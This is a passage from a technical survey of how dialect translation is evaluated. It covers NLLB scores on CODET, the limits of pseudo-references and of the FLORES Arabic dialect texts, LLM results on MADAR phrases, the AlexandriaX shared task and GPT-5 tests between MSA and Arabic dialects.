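CODET combines the atlases, the new translations, MADAR and TICO-19 into one benchmark with 891 varieties of twelve languages. But 807 of them are places in Italy and Switzerland, each counted as a separate variety. Alam and colleagues tested four versions of NLLB on it, with 600 million to 3.3 billion parameters, translating only into English.

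### Scores against human references

Alam and colleagues had human English translations to use as references for eight of the twelve languages. The table gives BLEU scores for the smallest and largest NLLB models they tested. Each percentage is the second variety's score as a percentage of the first's in that pair.

| Pair | NLLB 600M | NLLB 3.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Swahili | 28.51 | 33.34 |
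| Congolese Swahili | 17.48 (61%) | 19.77 (59%) |
| Bengali of Jessore | 20.76 | 23.24 |
| Bengali of Barisal | 11.22 (54%) | 12.06 (52%) |
| Central Kurdish of Sulaymaniyah | 12.32 | 13.31 |
| Central Kurdish of Sanandaj | 8.84 (72%) | 9.52 (72%) |
| Tigrinya of Ethiopia | 17.85 | 21.67 |
| Tigrinya of Eritrea | 14.83 (83%) | 18.31 (84%) |
| Indonesian | 32.70 | 36.52 |
| Standard Malay | 32.54 (100%) | 37.08 (102%) |

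Swahili shows the clearest dialect gap here, based on almost 2,000 sentences. Every model scores about 40% lower on Congolese Swahili than on coastal Swahili. In the 2023 audit, an NLLB model the same size as the smallest one here kept 82% of its coastal score on Congolese Swahili. The smallest model here keeps 61% when both varieties get the same sentences, so the audit's Tatoeba sentences may have hidden part of the gap. But the subject matter also changed, from everyday phrases to health information. If Congolese Swahili often uses French medical terms, health texts would be especially hard for a model trained on coastal Swahili.

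Alam and colleagues give no score for the standard Bengali sentences, so the Bengali figures compare two dialects, Jessore and Barisal. Standard Bengali developed partly from the speech of Jessore, which makes Jessore a fair substitute. Barisal scores 11 points lower, or about half as high. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test has only 200 short sentences, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few phrases that happened to score badly.

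Malay and Indonesian, both standard varieties, score within about half a BLEU point of each other. Dari (the Persian of Afghanistan) and Iranian Farsi are also within half a point. These pairs are a useful check on the method because they show that two varieties can differ in vocabulary and spelling and still score nearly the same when both have schools, publishers and plenty of text.

The Swahili scores are also relevant to the audit's claim that better systems have wider gaps. From the smallest NLLB model to the largest, the gap between coastal and Congolese Swahili grows from 11.0 to 13.6 points, while the ratio of the Congolese score to the coastal score falls only from 61% to 59%. In Bengali, Kurdish and Tigrinya, the larger model also has a wider gap in points but nearly the same ratio. Whether the gap grew therefore depends on whether it is measured in points or as a ratio. Both Swahili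 varieties gain from the larger model, coastal by 4.8 points and Congolese by 2.3. The NLLB comparison is better evidence than the comparison of Google with OPUS-MT because the NLLB models belong to one family and translate identical sentences.

These scores are less certain than the ratios. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's paper on the model, reports TICO-19 scores into English of 49.6 from Swahili, 54.3 from Indonesian and 58.8 from Malay. The scores in CODET are about a third lower for all three languages. Meta's scores come from the full NLLB model, which has 54 billion parameters, but its size can explain only part of the difference. On Meta's own test set, the full model beats even the 600-million-parameter version by less than five chrF++ points into English. The similar drop in all three languages suggests a general cause, such as different settings or a different selection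 of sentences, which would affect the ratios much less.

Even when every variety is tested on the same sentences, the size of the gap depends on which sentences are used. On travel phrases, the MSA-trained system of Sajjad and colleagues scored 11.4 from the dialect of Tunis, 26% of its MSA score. On weblog sentences it scored 8.2 from Tunisian, 49% of its MSA score. The gap was smaller on the weblogs because the system translated them badly from every variety, including MSA. Its score from Egyptian on the weblogs was 83% of its MSA score. Egyptian had an advantage because the English references were translated from the Egyptian originals, while the versions in other varieties are themselves translations.

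### Pseudo-references

For Italian, Swiss German and some other languages, Alam and colleagues had no English references. They also did without them for Arabic, although the MADAR phrases began as English sentences. In these cases they scored the system against itself. In their notation,

- $x$ is the sentence in the dialect,
- $\tilde{x}$ is the same sentence in the standard variety,
- $y$ is the system's translation of $x$,
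- $\tilde{y}$ is the system's translation of $\tilde{x}$.

They then treat $\tilde{y}$, called a pseudo-reference, as if it were the reference and compute $\text{BLEU}(y, \tilde{y})$, reasoning that a robust system should give the same English for two sentences with the same meaning. In one of their examples, Google Translate perfectly translated a standard Italian sentence meaning "They stole the painting", but it copied the words of the version from Alassio, a town on the Ligurian coast, without translating them. The pseudo-reference was therefore correct, and the copied sentence would rightly score close to zero.

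The method works less well when the system also mistranslates the standard sentence. Alam and colleagues give the example of a Kurdish sentence meaning "In the elevator, I feel dizzy". An NLLB model translated the standard version as "I've been spinning around in the mosque" and the Erbil dialect version as "I'm in a mosque". They had human references for Kurdish, so the error in the standard translation did no harm. With a pseudo-reference, the word "mosque" in the Erbil translation would have counted as a match, and a dialect translation with the correct word "elevator" would have lost points.

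A pseudo-reference score therefore measures consistency. A useless system that gave the same English sentence for every input would score 100. Scores also can't be safely compared between models, because each model has its own pseudo-references, and a higher score may only mean that a model repeats its own errors more consistently. A dialect can also score well below 100 even if the system translates it perfectly, because two good translations of the same sentence often differ in wording.

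The Swiss German scores need careful reading because they measure how closely the English from Swiss German matches the model's own English from Standard German. The 3.3-billion-parameter model scores between 45 and 48 for every German-speaking canton. Those scores would count as high quality on Google's BLEU scale and are far above the 17 that NLLB scored on Swiss German in the 2023 audit, but the audit used human references. Here Standard German would score 100 by definition, because its translation is the pseudo-reference. A score of 45 means that the two English translations share roughly fewer than half of their word sequences, and it does not show whether either translation is right.

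### Geographical patterns

The most consistent finding from these tests is that varieties close to the standard score higher. Within one country or region, these are often the varieties spoken near where the standard arose.

The pseudo-reference results for Arabic can be checked against human references, because Sajjad and colleagues used the English versions of the MADAR phrases. The table shows scores for their MSA-trained system and for the largest NLLB model in CODET. The columns differ in both system and reference, so only the order of the cities can be compared.

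| Variety | MSA-trained system, human reference | NLLB 3.3B, pseudo-reference |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 43.4 | (100 by definition) |
| Riyadh | 40.7 | 47.6 |
| Muscat | 39.5 | 44.1 |
| Khartoum | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| Alexandria | 34.5 | 45.0 |
| Baghdad | 28.3 | 40.0 |
| Damascus | 25.9 | 38.5 |
| Fes | 20.9 | 40.9 |
| Algiers | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Beirut | 17.0 | 34.8 |
| Rabat | 14.7 | 34.0 |
| Tunis | 11.4 | 28.1 |
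| Sfax | 10.8 | 24.5 |

Of the 25 cities, the same four score highest in both columns, and the two Tunisian cities score lowest in both. Pseudo-references therefore do not explain the gap between the Maghreb and the eastern Arab world. Because every city has a COMET score above 0.8, Alam and colleagues conclude that NLLB handles most Arabic dialects fairly well. The BLEU scores for the same outputs are less encouraging, with Sfax scoring about half as high as Riyadh.

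Sajjad and colleagues examined the words unknown to their system and found a likely reason for the difference between the Iraqi and Tunisian results. Both dialects have many words that do not occur in MSA text. In the Iraqi phrases, several of these are MSA words with a changed sound or ending, which the system can split into known pieces. The unknown Tunisian words are mostly borrowings, such as a French word for "fries" and a Turkish one for "hospital", or purely local words, so splitting them gives nothing useful.

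Differences within a country can be as large as those between regions. Riyadh scores ten points above Jeddah on NLLB, and Fes seven points above Rabat. These gaps may partly reflect real differences between the dialects, but they may also reflect how close to MSA the translators in each city chose to write.

For Italy, Alam and colleagues report only COMET scores in detail. They left the source sentence out of COMET's input because including a dialect source lowered the score of every Basque variety in their trial. On their map, scores fall with distance from Tuscany, where standard Italian began. The five highest-scoring regions include Tuscany and nearby Umbria, Lazio and Marche.

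Geographic distance is only a rough guide to how much dialects differ. With the smallest NLLB model, Florence scores 0.92, Venice 0.84, Milan 0.74 and Bologna 0.64, although Bologna is much nearer to Florence than Venice is. Written Venetian probably resembles standard Italian more than written Bolognese does. NLLB's training on Venetian text, which it treats as a separate language, might explain its score for Venice, but DeltaLM, another translation model, which Alam and colleagues trained further on Italian–English pairs alone, also did far better on Venice (0.75) than on Bologna (0.57).

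The Italian comparison is also not strictly a same-content test, because people in different towns answered different questions and no sentence exists in all the varieties. For each variety with at least 100 sentences, Alam and colleagues averaged the scores of 100 random samples of 100 sentences each. This makes the samples equal in size, but the sentences still differ from town to town.

For Switzerland, they describe a decline from north to south, with higher scores near the German border. The figures support this only weakly. On the largest model, the cantons' COMET scores differ by at most 0.014 and their BLEU scores by three points. Glarus, Graubünden and Appenzell Innerrhoden, all in the east, have the highest BLEU scores, and Valais, Fribourg and Bern, in the west and south-west, have the lowest. Because the test has about 100 sentences per place, and their selection may already favour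 Standard German, it is safer to say that NLLB translates the Swiss dialects in this test about equally well.

Scores differ widely between dialects in the French Basque Country, where human reference translations are available. The smallest model scores 28 on the dialect of Urruna, a village near the Atlantic coast, and between 8 and 12 on most places in Soule, the easternmost province. Larger models do not help. The 3.3-billion-parameter model scores 23 on Urruna, almost five points less than the smallest.

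Faisal and colleagues found much the same in the translation part of DIALECTBENCH, but their results are not independent confirmation, because they took most of their translation data from CODET, used its pseudo-references and ran two of the same NLLB models. Using the better model for each variety, they report an average BLEU of 25.2 over 73 dialects in twelve clusters, with scores from 2.5 for Sakha to 43.1 for Riyadh. Sakha is a Turkic language of Siberia that few linguists would call a dialect of another language, so the average reflects more than dialect gaps. For the regions of Italy and Switzerland, the average is 33.0, with scores from 13.0 for Sardinia to 44.1 for the canton of Uri.

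Norwegian is an exception to the usual pattern. Faisal and colleagues used Nynorsk, a written standard based largely on western dialects, as the standard variety, but NLLB still did better on the eastern dialects, which they call surprising. This may be because Bokmål, the more common written standard, is closer to eastern speech, and NLLB was probably trained on far more of it.

### What a perfect translation into the wrong variety would score

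All the results so far concern translation out of the dialect. For translation into it, each dialect needs its own reference, and a system can lose points simply by writing the standard variety. Meta's researchers showed how many points with FLORES-200, the test set they published with NLLB, which has the same sentences in English, MSA and several Arabic dialects. They scored the human references for six dialects against the human MSA reference, as if the dialect text were a machine translation into MSA.

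This score is the BLEU a flawless translation gets when it is in the wrong variety, and no machine translation is involved. Swapping the two texts changes the result little, so the figures also indicate what a system would score if a user asked for the dialect and it returned the MSA reference word for word. The table gives spBLEU, with NLLB's scores when translating from English for comparison.

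| Dialect | Origin of the dialect text | Dialect reference against MSA reference | NLLB output against dialect reference | NLLB output against NLLB's MSA output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Najdi (central Saudi Arabia) | adapted from MSA | 94.8 | 36.7 | 62.8 |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen) | adapted from MSA | 73.2 | 26.9 | 47.3 |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | adapted from MSA | 61.8 | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| Tunisian | adapted from MSA | 50.5 | 19.9 | 31.6 |
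| Egyptian | translated from English | 41.9 | 32.1 | 54.5 |
| South Levantine | translated from English | 32.6 | 36.3 | 58.5 |

A system that wrote perfect MSA instead of Najdi would score about 95 against the Najdi reference, so a high score there is no evidence that a system can write Najdi. The same perfect MSA would score only about 33 against the South Levantine reference, although most educated readers in Amman or Jerusalem would understand it. A score in the low 30s could therefore come from either a flawless translation into MSA or a mediocre one into South Levantine.

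The figures in the first four rows are high because translators wrote these dialect versions by editing the MSA text where they thought it needed changing, so the two references share all the wording they left alone. An MSA translation by somebody else would match the dialect references far less. The Egyptian and South Levantine texts are separate translations of the English, so their figures are a better guide to how ordinary, high-quality MSA would score.

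NLLB's output into Egyptian scores 32.1, ten points lower than the human MSA translation would score against the same Egyptian reference. A system that ignored the dialect and wrote excellent MSA would therefore beat NLLB on this test. NLLB scores higher than the MSA translation would only for South Levantine, by about four points, which suggests that it writes some Levantine.

The last column helps show whether NLLB writes dialect at all when given a dialect label, which the 2023 audit left open. Its Egyptian and South Levantine outputs are closer to its own MSA output than the human texts in these dialects are to the human MSA text. Some similarity is natural between two outputs of one model, but the vocabulary also suggests that NLLB writes a form of dialect closer to MSA than people do. In the human South Levantine text, 42% of the words in an average sentence do not occur in the matching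 MSA sentence, compared with 25% in NLLB's output.

Mesopotamian is the opposite case. In NLLB's output, 44% of the words are absent from its MSA version, compared with only 23% in the human reference. The output may be poor Arabic, but it may also be more Iraqi than the reference. If so, the score of 11.8 is low partly because the model wrote the dialect the user asked for.

Meta's researchers also tested translation into English, where all varieties share the same reference. NLLB scores 48.3 from MSA, 46.8 from Najdi, 40.7 from Egyptian and 38.6 from Tunisian, so even the Tunisian score is 80% of the MSA score. South Levantine, whose text differs most from MSA, scores 48.2. The researchers suggest that a text translated directly from English may stay closer to English phrasing, which would make it easier to translate back. How a dialect text was produced can therefore affect its score as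 much as the dialect itself.

### Doubts about the dialect texts

The Najdi figure may not reflect real Najdi, because only 3% of the words in an average sentence of the Najdi text differ from the MSA version. Some similarity is expected, since FLORES sentences come from encyclopaedia and news-like articles, and Arabic speakers use more formal language for such subjects. But formality affects all the dialects, so it cannot explain why the Tunisian text differs from MSA ten times as much as the Najdi text does.

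*Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), a paper mainly about errors in the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu texts, collects users' complaints from the FLORES project's public issue pages that the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Najdi and Moroccan texts are too similar to Standard Arabic. Meta's own figures support this to different degrees for the first three. Moroccan is not among the six dialects in Meta's comparison, but El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues (2026), in *Alexandria*, repeat the complaint that its text is essentially Standard Arabic.

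Speech data has a related problem. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) found that in FLEURS, a set of recorded sentences, the text prompts labeled with the code for Egyptian Arabic are almost entirely MSA. The reason is probably harmless, since the code format required a country, no country code stands for the whole Arab world, and the makers may have picked Egypt. Still, someone who trusted the label would conclude that a system that knows only MSA is good at Egyptian Arabic.

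Developers still use the FLORES texts, now in an updated version called FLORES+. *Jais 2* (2026) and *Jais 3* (2026), which introduce Arabic-centred language models, both use eight of its Arabic dialects for translation tests. *Jais 2* includes translation from the dialects into MSA, the direction in which the problem is worst. A program that "translated" Najdi into MSA by copying the input unchanged would score exactly Meta's figure of 94.8.

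MADAR has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Speakers translated its sentences from English into the dialect of their own city, so the wording does not come from an MSA text, and the scores for Tunis and Beirut show that much of it is far from MSA. But the sentences are all travel phrases, and they average fewer than six words by El Mekki and colleagues' count, compared with 18 in FLORES+. Such short phrases give a system little context for guessing an unknown word, and one misunderstood word can spoil the whole phrase. Sajjad and colleagues found that their system often confused words that have one meaning in a dialect and another in MSA. For example, it translated a Moroccan word for "take me" as "my debt".

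El Mekki and colleagues built Alexandria to avoid both problems. Speakers from 13 countries translated short English conversations about subjects such as health, farming and shopping. They were told to avoid formal MSA and had no fixed spelling to follow. A second speaker from the same country reviewed each conversation. The reviewers left 68% of the turns unchanged and made small corrections to most of the rest. Reviewers rated the final text 9.0 out of 10 for authenticity. The translators still used MSA for some technical terms that the dialects have no words for.

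NLLB scores much lower on this material than on FLORES. The 3.3-billion-parameter model reaches 17.2 spBLEU from English into Egyptian and 10.6 into Tunisian, compared with the 32.1 and 19.9 that Meta's researchers measured on FLORES-200. Some of the drop comes from the smaller model and the conversational style, so its size does not show how much the FLORES texts inflate the scores of a system that leans towards MSA.

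Alexandria, however, lacks the main advantage of a same-content test. El Mekki and colleagues had a language model write separate conversations for each country to suit local life, and there is no human MSA version. A lower score for Morocco than for Egypt may again come from differences in the sentences, and the dataset alone cannot show how far a dialect's scores fall below those for MSA. It is better suited to comparing systems on one dialect.

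## Tests of large language models on Arabic and other dialects

General language models may reply in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) even when asked for Tunisian or Omani Arabic. In 2026, several research groups published tests of how well these models translate to and from Arabic dialects. The results may not carry over to Swiss German or Congolese Swahili, because Arabic has far more dialect data for training and testing.

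### Seventeen models on the MADAR phrases

In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) tested 17 language models on the MADAR travel phrases from 25 Arab cities, which they grouped by country into 15 dialects besides MSA. Four of the models specialise in Arabic, eleven are open multilingual models, and two, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, are smaller commercial models from OpenAI.

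The models score higher when translating into English than in the reverse direction, and they differ less from one another, even though the prompt did not tell them which dialect a phrase came from. Jon and colleagues conclude that most of the models can produce high-quality English from dialect. They base this on automatic scores, because their human raters assessed only translations into Egyptian. The largest Jais 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, has the best score on every test file.

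The prompt for translation from English named the variety by country, as in "Egyptian Arabic". The table gives BLEU for 11 of the 17 models over all the test files together, including the MSA ones.

| Model | Parameters | BLEU from English |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 (large) | 70 billion | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not public | 15.0 |
| Jais 2 (small) | 8 billion | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | not public | 12.4 |
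| Command R (August 2024) | 32 billion | 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 10.5 |
| Command A Translate | 111 billion | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 8.6 |
| Nile-Chat | 12 billion | 7.3 |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 4.6 |

Eleven of the 17 models score below 10, a range that Google describes as almost useless in its published scale. Larger models do not always score higher. The small Jais 2 model scores well above Llama 3.3, which has almost nine times as many parameters, and above Command A Translate, a model built for translation.

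Some of this output is better than "almost useless." EuroLLM mostly writes MSA whichever dialect the prompt names, and human raters found its "Egyptian" translations accurate in meaning, though mostly not Egyptian. Nile-Chat writes Egyptian or Sudanese whichever dialect is requested, as its makers intended, so it loses points on the other dialects even where the translation is good.

Jon and colleagues found these defaults partly by having the large Jais 2 model classify the dialect of each output. Such classifiers are imprecise. When they used Gemma 3 instead, it labelled noticeably more of the texts as Lebanese, including texts from other countries. These models can probably detect a shift between MSA and dialect more easily than a shift between two neighbouring dialects.

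Before scoring, the researchers also merged several Arabic letters that writers often use interchangeably, in both the outputs and the references. This removes some of the penalty for inconsistent spelling and probably makes the scores a little higher than in a study without that step. Words that differ by more than those letters still count as mismatches.

The high scores may partly reflect memorization. MADAR has been public since 2018, and most developers do not publish their training data, so some models may have seen the test phrases. The results for Jais 2 are somewhat suspicious. On chrF, GPT-4.1-mini has the best score on 16 of the 32 test files and the large Jais 2 model on 14, but across all files combined Jais 2 leads by seven chrF points and ten BLEU points, so it must be far ahead on some of the files, or on the largest ones. Training on MADAR phrases could produce that pattern,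 but so could better knowledge of particular dialects. Jon and colleagues point out that low scores are informative either way, because a model that scores only 5 after possibly seeing the answers clearly does not produce the dialect.

### Naming the dialect in the prompt

Jon and colleagues also gave the models a prompt that asked only for "Arabic". Comparing the two prompts shows how much of a low score comes from the model writing the wrong variety. The table gives the BLEU scores for GPT-4.1-mini.

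| Variety | Prompt asks for "Arabic" | Prompt names the variety | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 | +17.6 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 | +16.0 |
| Palestinian | 5.4 | 20.9 | +15.5 |
| Jordanian | 5.7 | 20.7 | +15.0 |
| Lebanese | 3.3 | 14.0 | +10.7 |
| Iraqi | 5.9 | 14.6 | +8.7 |
| Sudanese | 11.1 | 19.3 | +8.2 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 | +7.4 |
| Qatari | 6.6 | 14.0 | +7.4 |
| Yemeni | 8.5 | 15.6 | +7.1 |
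| Libyan | 6.4 | 13.4 | +7.0 |
| Saudi | 9.5 | 16.1 | +6.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 | +5.0 |
| Algerian | 7.0 | 11.6 | +4.6 |
| MSA | 16.6 | 16.4 | −0.2 |
| Omani | 21.0 | 18.6 | −2.4 |

Naming the dialect raises the average score over the 15 dialects from 7.1 to 16.1. The MSA score barely changes, as one would expect if the model already treats "Arabic" as MSA. The model could already write a good deal of Egyptian or Syrian, but it did so only when asked for the dialect by name.

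The scores for the general prompt are very close to those of Google's translation service in the 2023 audit, for example 2.6 against Google's 2.1 into Tunisian and 21.0 against 19.8 into Omani. The two tests do not use exactly the same sentences, and the systems are of different kinds. The most likely reason for the match is that both systems wrote MSA, which supports the view that the audit's scores for translation into dialect were a poor measure of how well a system could write it.

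The prompt also changes the apparent dialect gap. The Egyptian score is 36% of the MSA score with the general prompt and 144% with the specific one. Because the references differ, the 144% isn't evidence that GPT-4.1-mini writes Egyptian better than MSA. But a researcher who ran only the general prompt would have reported a large gap for Egyptian, most of it caused by the wording of the prompt.

Omani is the only dialect where naming the variety in the prompt lowers the score. The general prompt, which presumably produces MSA, scores 21.0 against the Omani reference and only 16.6 against the MSA reference, so the Omani test text must be very close to MSA, at least for these phrases. Earlier results fit this, since both Google and the MSA-trained system of Sajjad, Abdelali and colleagues scored almost as high on Omani as on MSA. When prompted for Omani Arabic, the model probably adds dialect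 words that the translators from Muscat did not use. These words lower the BLEU score whether they are wrong for Oman or are used in Muscat speech but not in the translators' more formal writing.

Tunisian has the lowest score with either prompt. Its score triples when the prompt names the dialect, but only to 7.6, and Moroccan and Algerian also stay below 12. The model may be worse at these dialects, or it may use different spellings and loanwords from the reference. The prompts also use one country name for several local dialects, such as those of Tunis and Sfax, which Jon and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

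### The AlexandriaX competition

AlexandriaX was a 2026 shared task, a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same test data. Its material came from Alexandria, the collection of translated conversations from 13 countries. *The First Shared Task on Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Alexandria contains about 107,000 turns of conversation in eleven subject areas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the English side. Each turn comes with information about the people talking, including their gender, which affects Arabic verb and pronoun forms. For the competition, the organisers held back a test set of about 1,000 turns per dialect and gave the teams only the English. Systems are therefore much less likely to have seen these reference translations than MADAR's.

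Teams could enter a restricted track, which allowed only Alexandria's training data and models with at most five billion parameters, and an open track, which allowed any model and data. All scores are in spBLEU and are not comparable with the BLEU scores above. A team called Thakaa had the best average over the 13 dialects in both tracks, scoring 33.49 in the open track and 30.42 in the restricted one. The organisers' baseline, a three-billion-parameter Arabic model that they trained further on Alexandria, scored 21.17.

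The averages hide large differences between dialects. The next table compares the baseline, Thakaa's open-track system and a mid-ranking restricted-track system described in *Rosetta at AlexandriaX-2026* (Esmaeil, Rena and colleagues, 2026). It also gives the number of training turns Alexandria provides for each dialect.

| Dialect | Training turns | Baseline | Rosetta (restricted) | Thakaa (open) |
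|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 6,071 | 29.34 | 34.73 | 42.92 |
| Jordanian | 5,501 | 27.61 | 33.39 | 38.80 |
| Omani | 6,280 | 20.33 | 26.07 | 38.10 |
| Egyptian | 3,108 | 26.22 | 30.85 | 37.54 |
| Saudi | 8,470 | 25.22 | 30.56 | 36.95 |
| Palestinian | 14,933 | 24.27 | 30.55 | 36.04 |
| Lebanese | 8,906 | 24.34 | 29.70 | 35.75 |
| Tunisian | 2,034 | 19.65 | 26.12 | 33.16 |
| Sudanese | 0 | 18.47 | 21.59 | 30.32 |
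| Libyan | 0 | 18.18 | 19.82 | 29.45 |
| Yemeni | 3,089 | 16.73 | 22.36 | 28.57 |
| Moroccan | 2,573 | 14.97 | 21.42 | 27.57 |
| Mauritanian | 5,515 | 9.83 | 12.13 | 20.18 |

Every team in both tracks has its lowest score on Mauritanian. Rosetta scores 12.13 on it, about 39% of its Egyptian score. Mauritanian has more Alexandria training turns than Egyptian and almost three times as many as Tunisian, so a shortage of them cannot be the reason. Larger and better systems narrow the relative gap but do not close it. Thakaa's Mauritanian score, for example, is 54% of its Egyptian score.

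These differences are not strictly dialect gaps, because Alexandria has no MSA version and its conversations differ from country to country. Every system does worst on Mauritanian, but that could be due to the references, which are the same for all systems. If the Mauritanian translators spelled words less consistently than the Syrian ones, every system would lose points on Mauritanian.

Esmaeil and colleagues examined some of the low scores of their system, Rosetta, and found that part of the loss comes from style. In one Egyptian example, the English reads "Not at all, please, go ahead. I hope everything is okay." The human translator shortened it to two Arabic words, roughly "Go ahead. All well?" Rosetta translated every part of the English, so its sentence was fluent but too literal and shared little with the reference. The researchers found this pattern repeatedly in the 20 lowest-scoring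 Egyptian outputs. An Egyptian reader might find such a translation stiff but would understand it.

Language mixing is a related problem. Arabic speakers often keep foreign words in Latin letters, as in an Egyptian reference with the English words "scan" and "notification". Rosetta tended to write everything in Arabic script. In 319 Moroccan development examples, more than a quarter of the total, the reference contains Latin letters and Rosetta's output has none. The same happened in 148 Lebanese, 123 Tunisian and 70 Egyptian examples. Each such word counts as a mismatch even if the Arabic word means the same, so language mixing probably lowers the Moroccan score more than the Egyptian one. Rosetta also made the opposite error in 212 Tunisian examples, using Latin letters where the reference has only Arabic script.

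The competition still shows considerable progress on individual dialects. Thakaa scores about twice as high as the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model on Alexandria when translating into Egyptian, and three times as high into Tunisian. The comparison is rough because NLLB was not trained on Alexandria and its scores may come from a different part of the dataset. But even the small baseline, which was trained on Alexandria, scores about nine points above NLLB on both dialects. This suggests that a few thousand suitable examples could reduce some of NLLB's weakness on these conversations.

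The scores for single dialects are more informative than the overall ranking. The second-placed team, from Charles University in Prague, averaged 32.50 in the open track, one point less than Thakaa. It beat Thakaa on five dialects, including Egyptian and Moroccan, so its system would be a slightly better choice for those two. Thakaa led by almost nine points on Omani, which accounted for about two thirds of its lead in the average.

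### Translating from one dialect into another

AlexandriaX also tested direct translation in all 30 directions between Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Palestinian, Saudi and Tunisian Arabic. The test consists of 3,574 short questions to a bank. For this test, El Mekki and colleagues included a baseline that copies the source sentence unchanged, which shows how many points a system can get without translating anything.

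| System | spBLEU |
|---|---|
| Thakaa | 28.40 |
| ALEXIS | 25.84 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), no examples | 24.69 |
| NAMAA Community | 24.53 |
| L3IA | 14.07 |
| Copy of the source | 12.81 |

Copying the source unchanged scores 12.81, so L3IA's 14.07 is only slightly better than not translating. Copying scores 17.3 when the target is Lebanese but 5.1 when it is Tunisian, which suggests that the Tunisian questions share fewer words with those in the other dialects. A score of 15 is therefore well above copying for Tunisian but below it for Lebanese.

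The ALEXIS team's average score is misleading because its results vary widely by dialect. Its system scores highest into Saudi (37.6), Moroccan (33.6), Palestinian (29.4) and Tunisian (27.2), but slightly below the copying baseline into Egyptian and Lebanese, for which its training data was synthetic. The team also trained on an earlier version of the banking collection from which the organisers built the test. The system may therefore have learned how that collection's translators write, which would improve its score more than it would help a bank customer.

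Thakaa's system gained from the same kind of knowledge. It uses Gemma 4 without further training, but its prompt includes up to 32 sentences in the target dialect, which the team took from the test's own source questions. These examples raised the score from 24.7 to 27.9. They are not translations of the sentence in question, so they help mainly with vocabulary, spelling and style. *Exploring prompting for dialectical machine translation* tests GPT-4o-mini on the dialect of Irbid in northern Jordan, where examples in the prompt also helped. With pairs of dialect and MSA sentences, the model did slightly better than systems that the researchers had trained on the Irbid data.

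### GPT-5 between MSA and 13 dialects

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models on translation between Arabic dialects and MSA instead of English. The test used 3,471 short dialogues about daily life in 13 countries. An OpenAI model drafted each dialogue in MSA, and native speakers from the relevant country corrected it and translated it into their dialect. The prompts named the country and the region.

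GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost equal BLEU scores, at 27.6 and 27.3 from MSA into the dialects and 43.4 and 43.0 from the dialects into MSA. OpenAI's part in drafting the MSA text could have favoured GPT-5, but the near tie suggests that any such advantage was small. Newer models may score higher, since GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model and AlexandriaX teams have already used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to find errors in translations.

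The table compares GPT-5 with ALLaM, the best of the smaller Arabic-centred models in the test, which has seven billion parameters.

| Region | GPT-5, MSA into dialect | ALLaM, MSA into dialect | GPT-5, dialect into MSA | ALLaM, dialect into MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nile (Egypt, Sudan) | 32.5 | 23.1 | 42.7 | 39.4 |
| Gulf and Yemen | 30.4 | 24.1 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
| Levant | 26.6 | 20.5 | 45.4 | 42.6 |
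| North Africa | 24.1 | 13.2 | 41.6 | 39.1 |

Each model's scores for translation into MSA fall within about four points of one another across the four regions, and the small model stays within about three points of GPT-5. A model that translates North African dialect into MSA this well must interpret most of it correctly. Scores for translation into the dialect vary more by region, and ALLaM's North African score is little more than half of GPT-5's. As with the MADAR phrases, a model that can interpret a dialect cannot necessarily write it.

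The difference between 43.4 and 27.6 does not show how much weaker GPT-5 is in dialect, because the references differ. Al Kautsar and colleagues warn that their measures may exaggerate the difference.

The country scores are harder to interpret than the regional ones because a country can rank high in one direction and low in the other. Egyptian has GPT-5's highest score into the dialect (36.6) but one of the lowest into MSA (34.7). Jordanian scores 23.3 into the dialect but 54.5 into MSA, the highest of all. Tunisian is lowest in both directions, at 15.8 and 32.7. The differences between directions are more likely to come from how the translators worked than from how well GPT-5 knows each dialect, since better knowledge should raise both scores. Two people per country translated the dialogues, and a pair that followed the MSA closely would make it easier for a model to reconstruct the original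 wording.

Al Kautsar and colleagues measured dialectness with ALDi, an automatic score that is 0 for pure MSA and rises towards 1 the further a sentence is from MSA. The human dialect texts average 0.61, as does GPT-5's output. The eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averages only 0.10, so most of its output was close to MSA. Its BLEU scores are therefore a rough baseline for a model that doesn't write the dialect.

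| Dialect | Qwen3 (nearly MSA) | ALLaM | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libyan | 21.5 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| Emirati | 18.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 |
| Egyptian | 8.6 | 24.1 | 36.6 |
| Moroccan | 5.4 | 8.2 | 26.9 |
| Tunisian | 5.5 | 10.1 | 15.8 |

GPT-5 gets almost the same BLEU score translating into Libyan and Moroccan Arabic, but the Moroccan score is much better evidence that it can write the dialect. Output close to Modern Standard Arabic already scores 21.5 on the Libyan text but only 5.4 on the Moroccan text. GPT-5 improves on that by about 5 points in Libyan and 21 in Moroccan. On Libyan, ALLaM matches GPT-5 in BLEU, although an automatic judge rated its use of the dialect at 2.5 out of 5 and GPT-5's at 4.7.

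A high dialectness score does not guarantee a good translation either. Gemma 2, an older Google model with nine billion parameters, averages 0.53 on ALDi but only 7.1 BLEU, compared with 11.5 for Qwen3. The judge also gave it less than 2 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. For most readers, Qwen3's MSA would be more useful than Gemma 2's attempt at dialect. ALDi measures only distance from MSA, so it also cannot show whether a model has written the right dialect.

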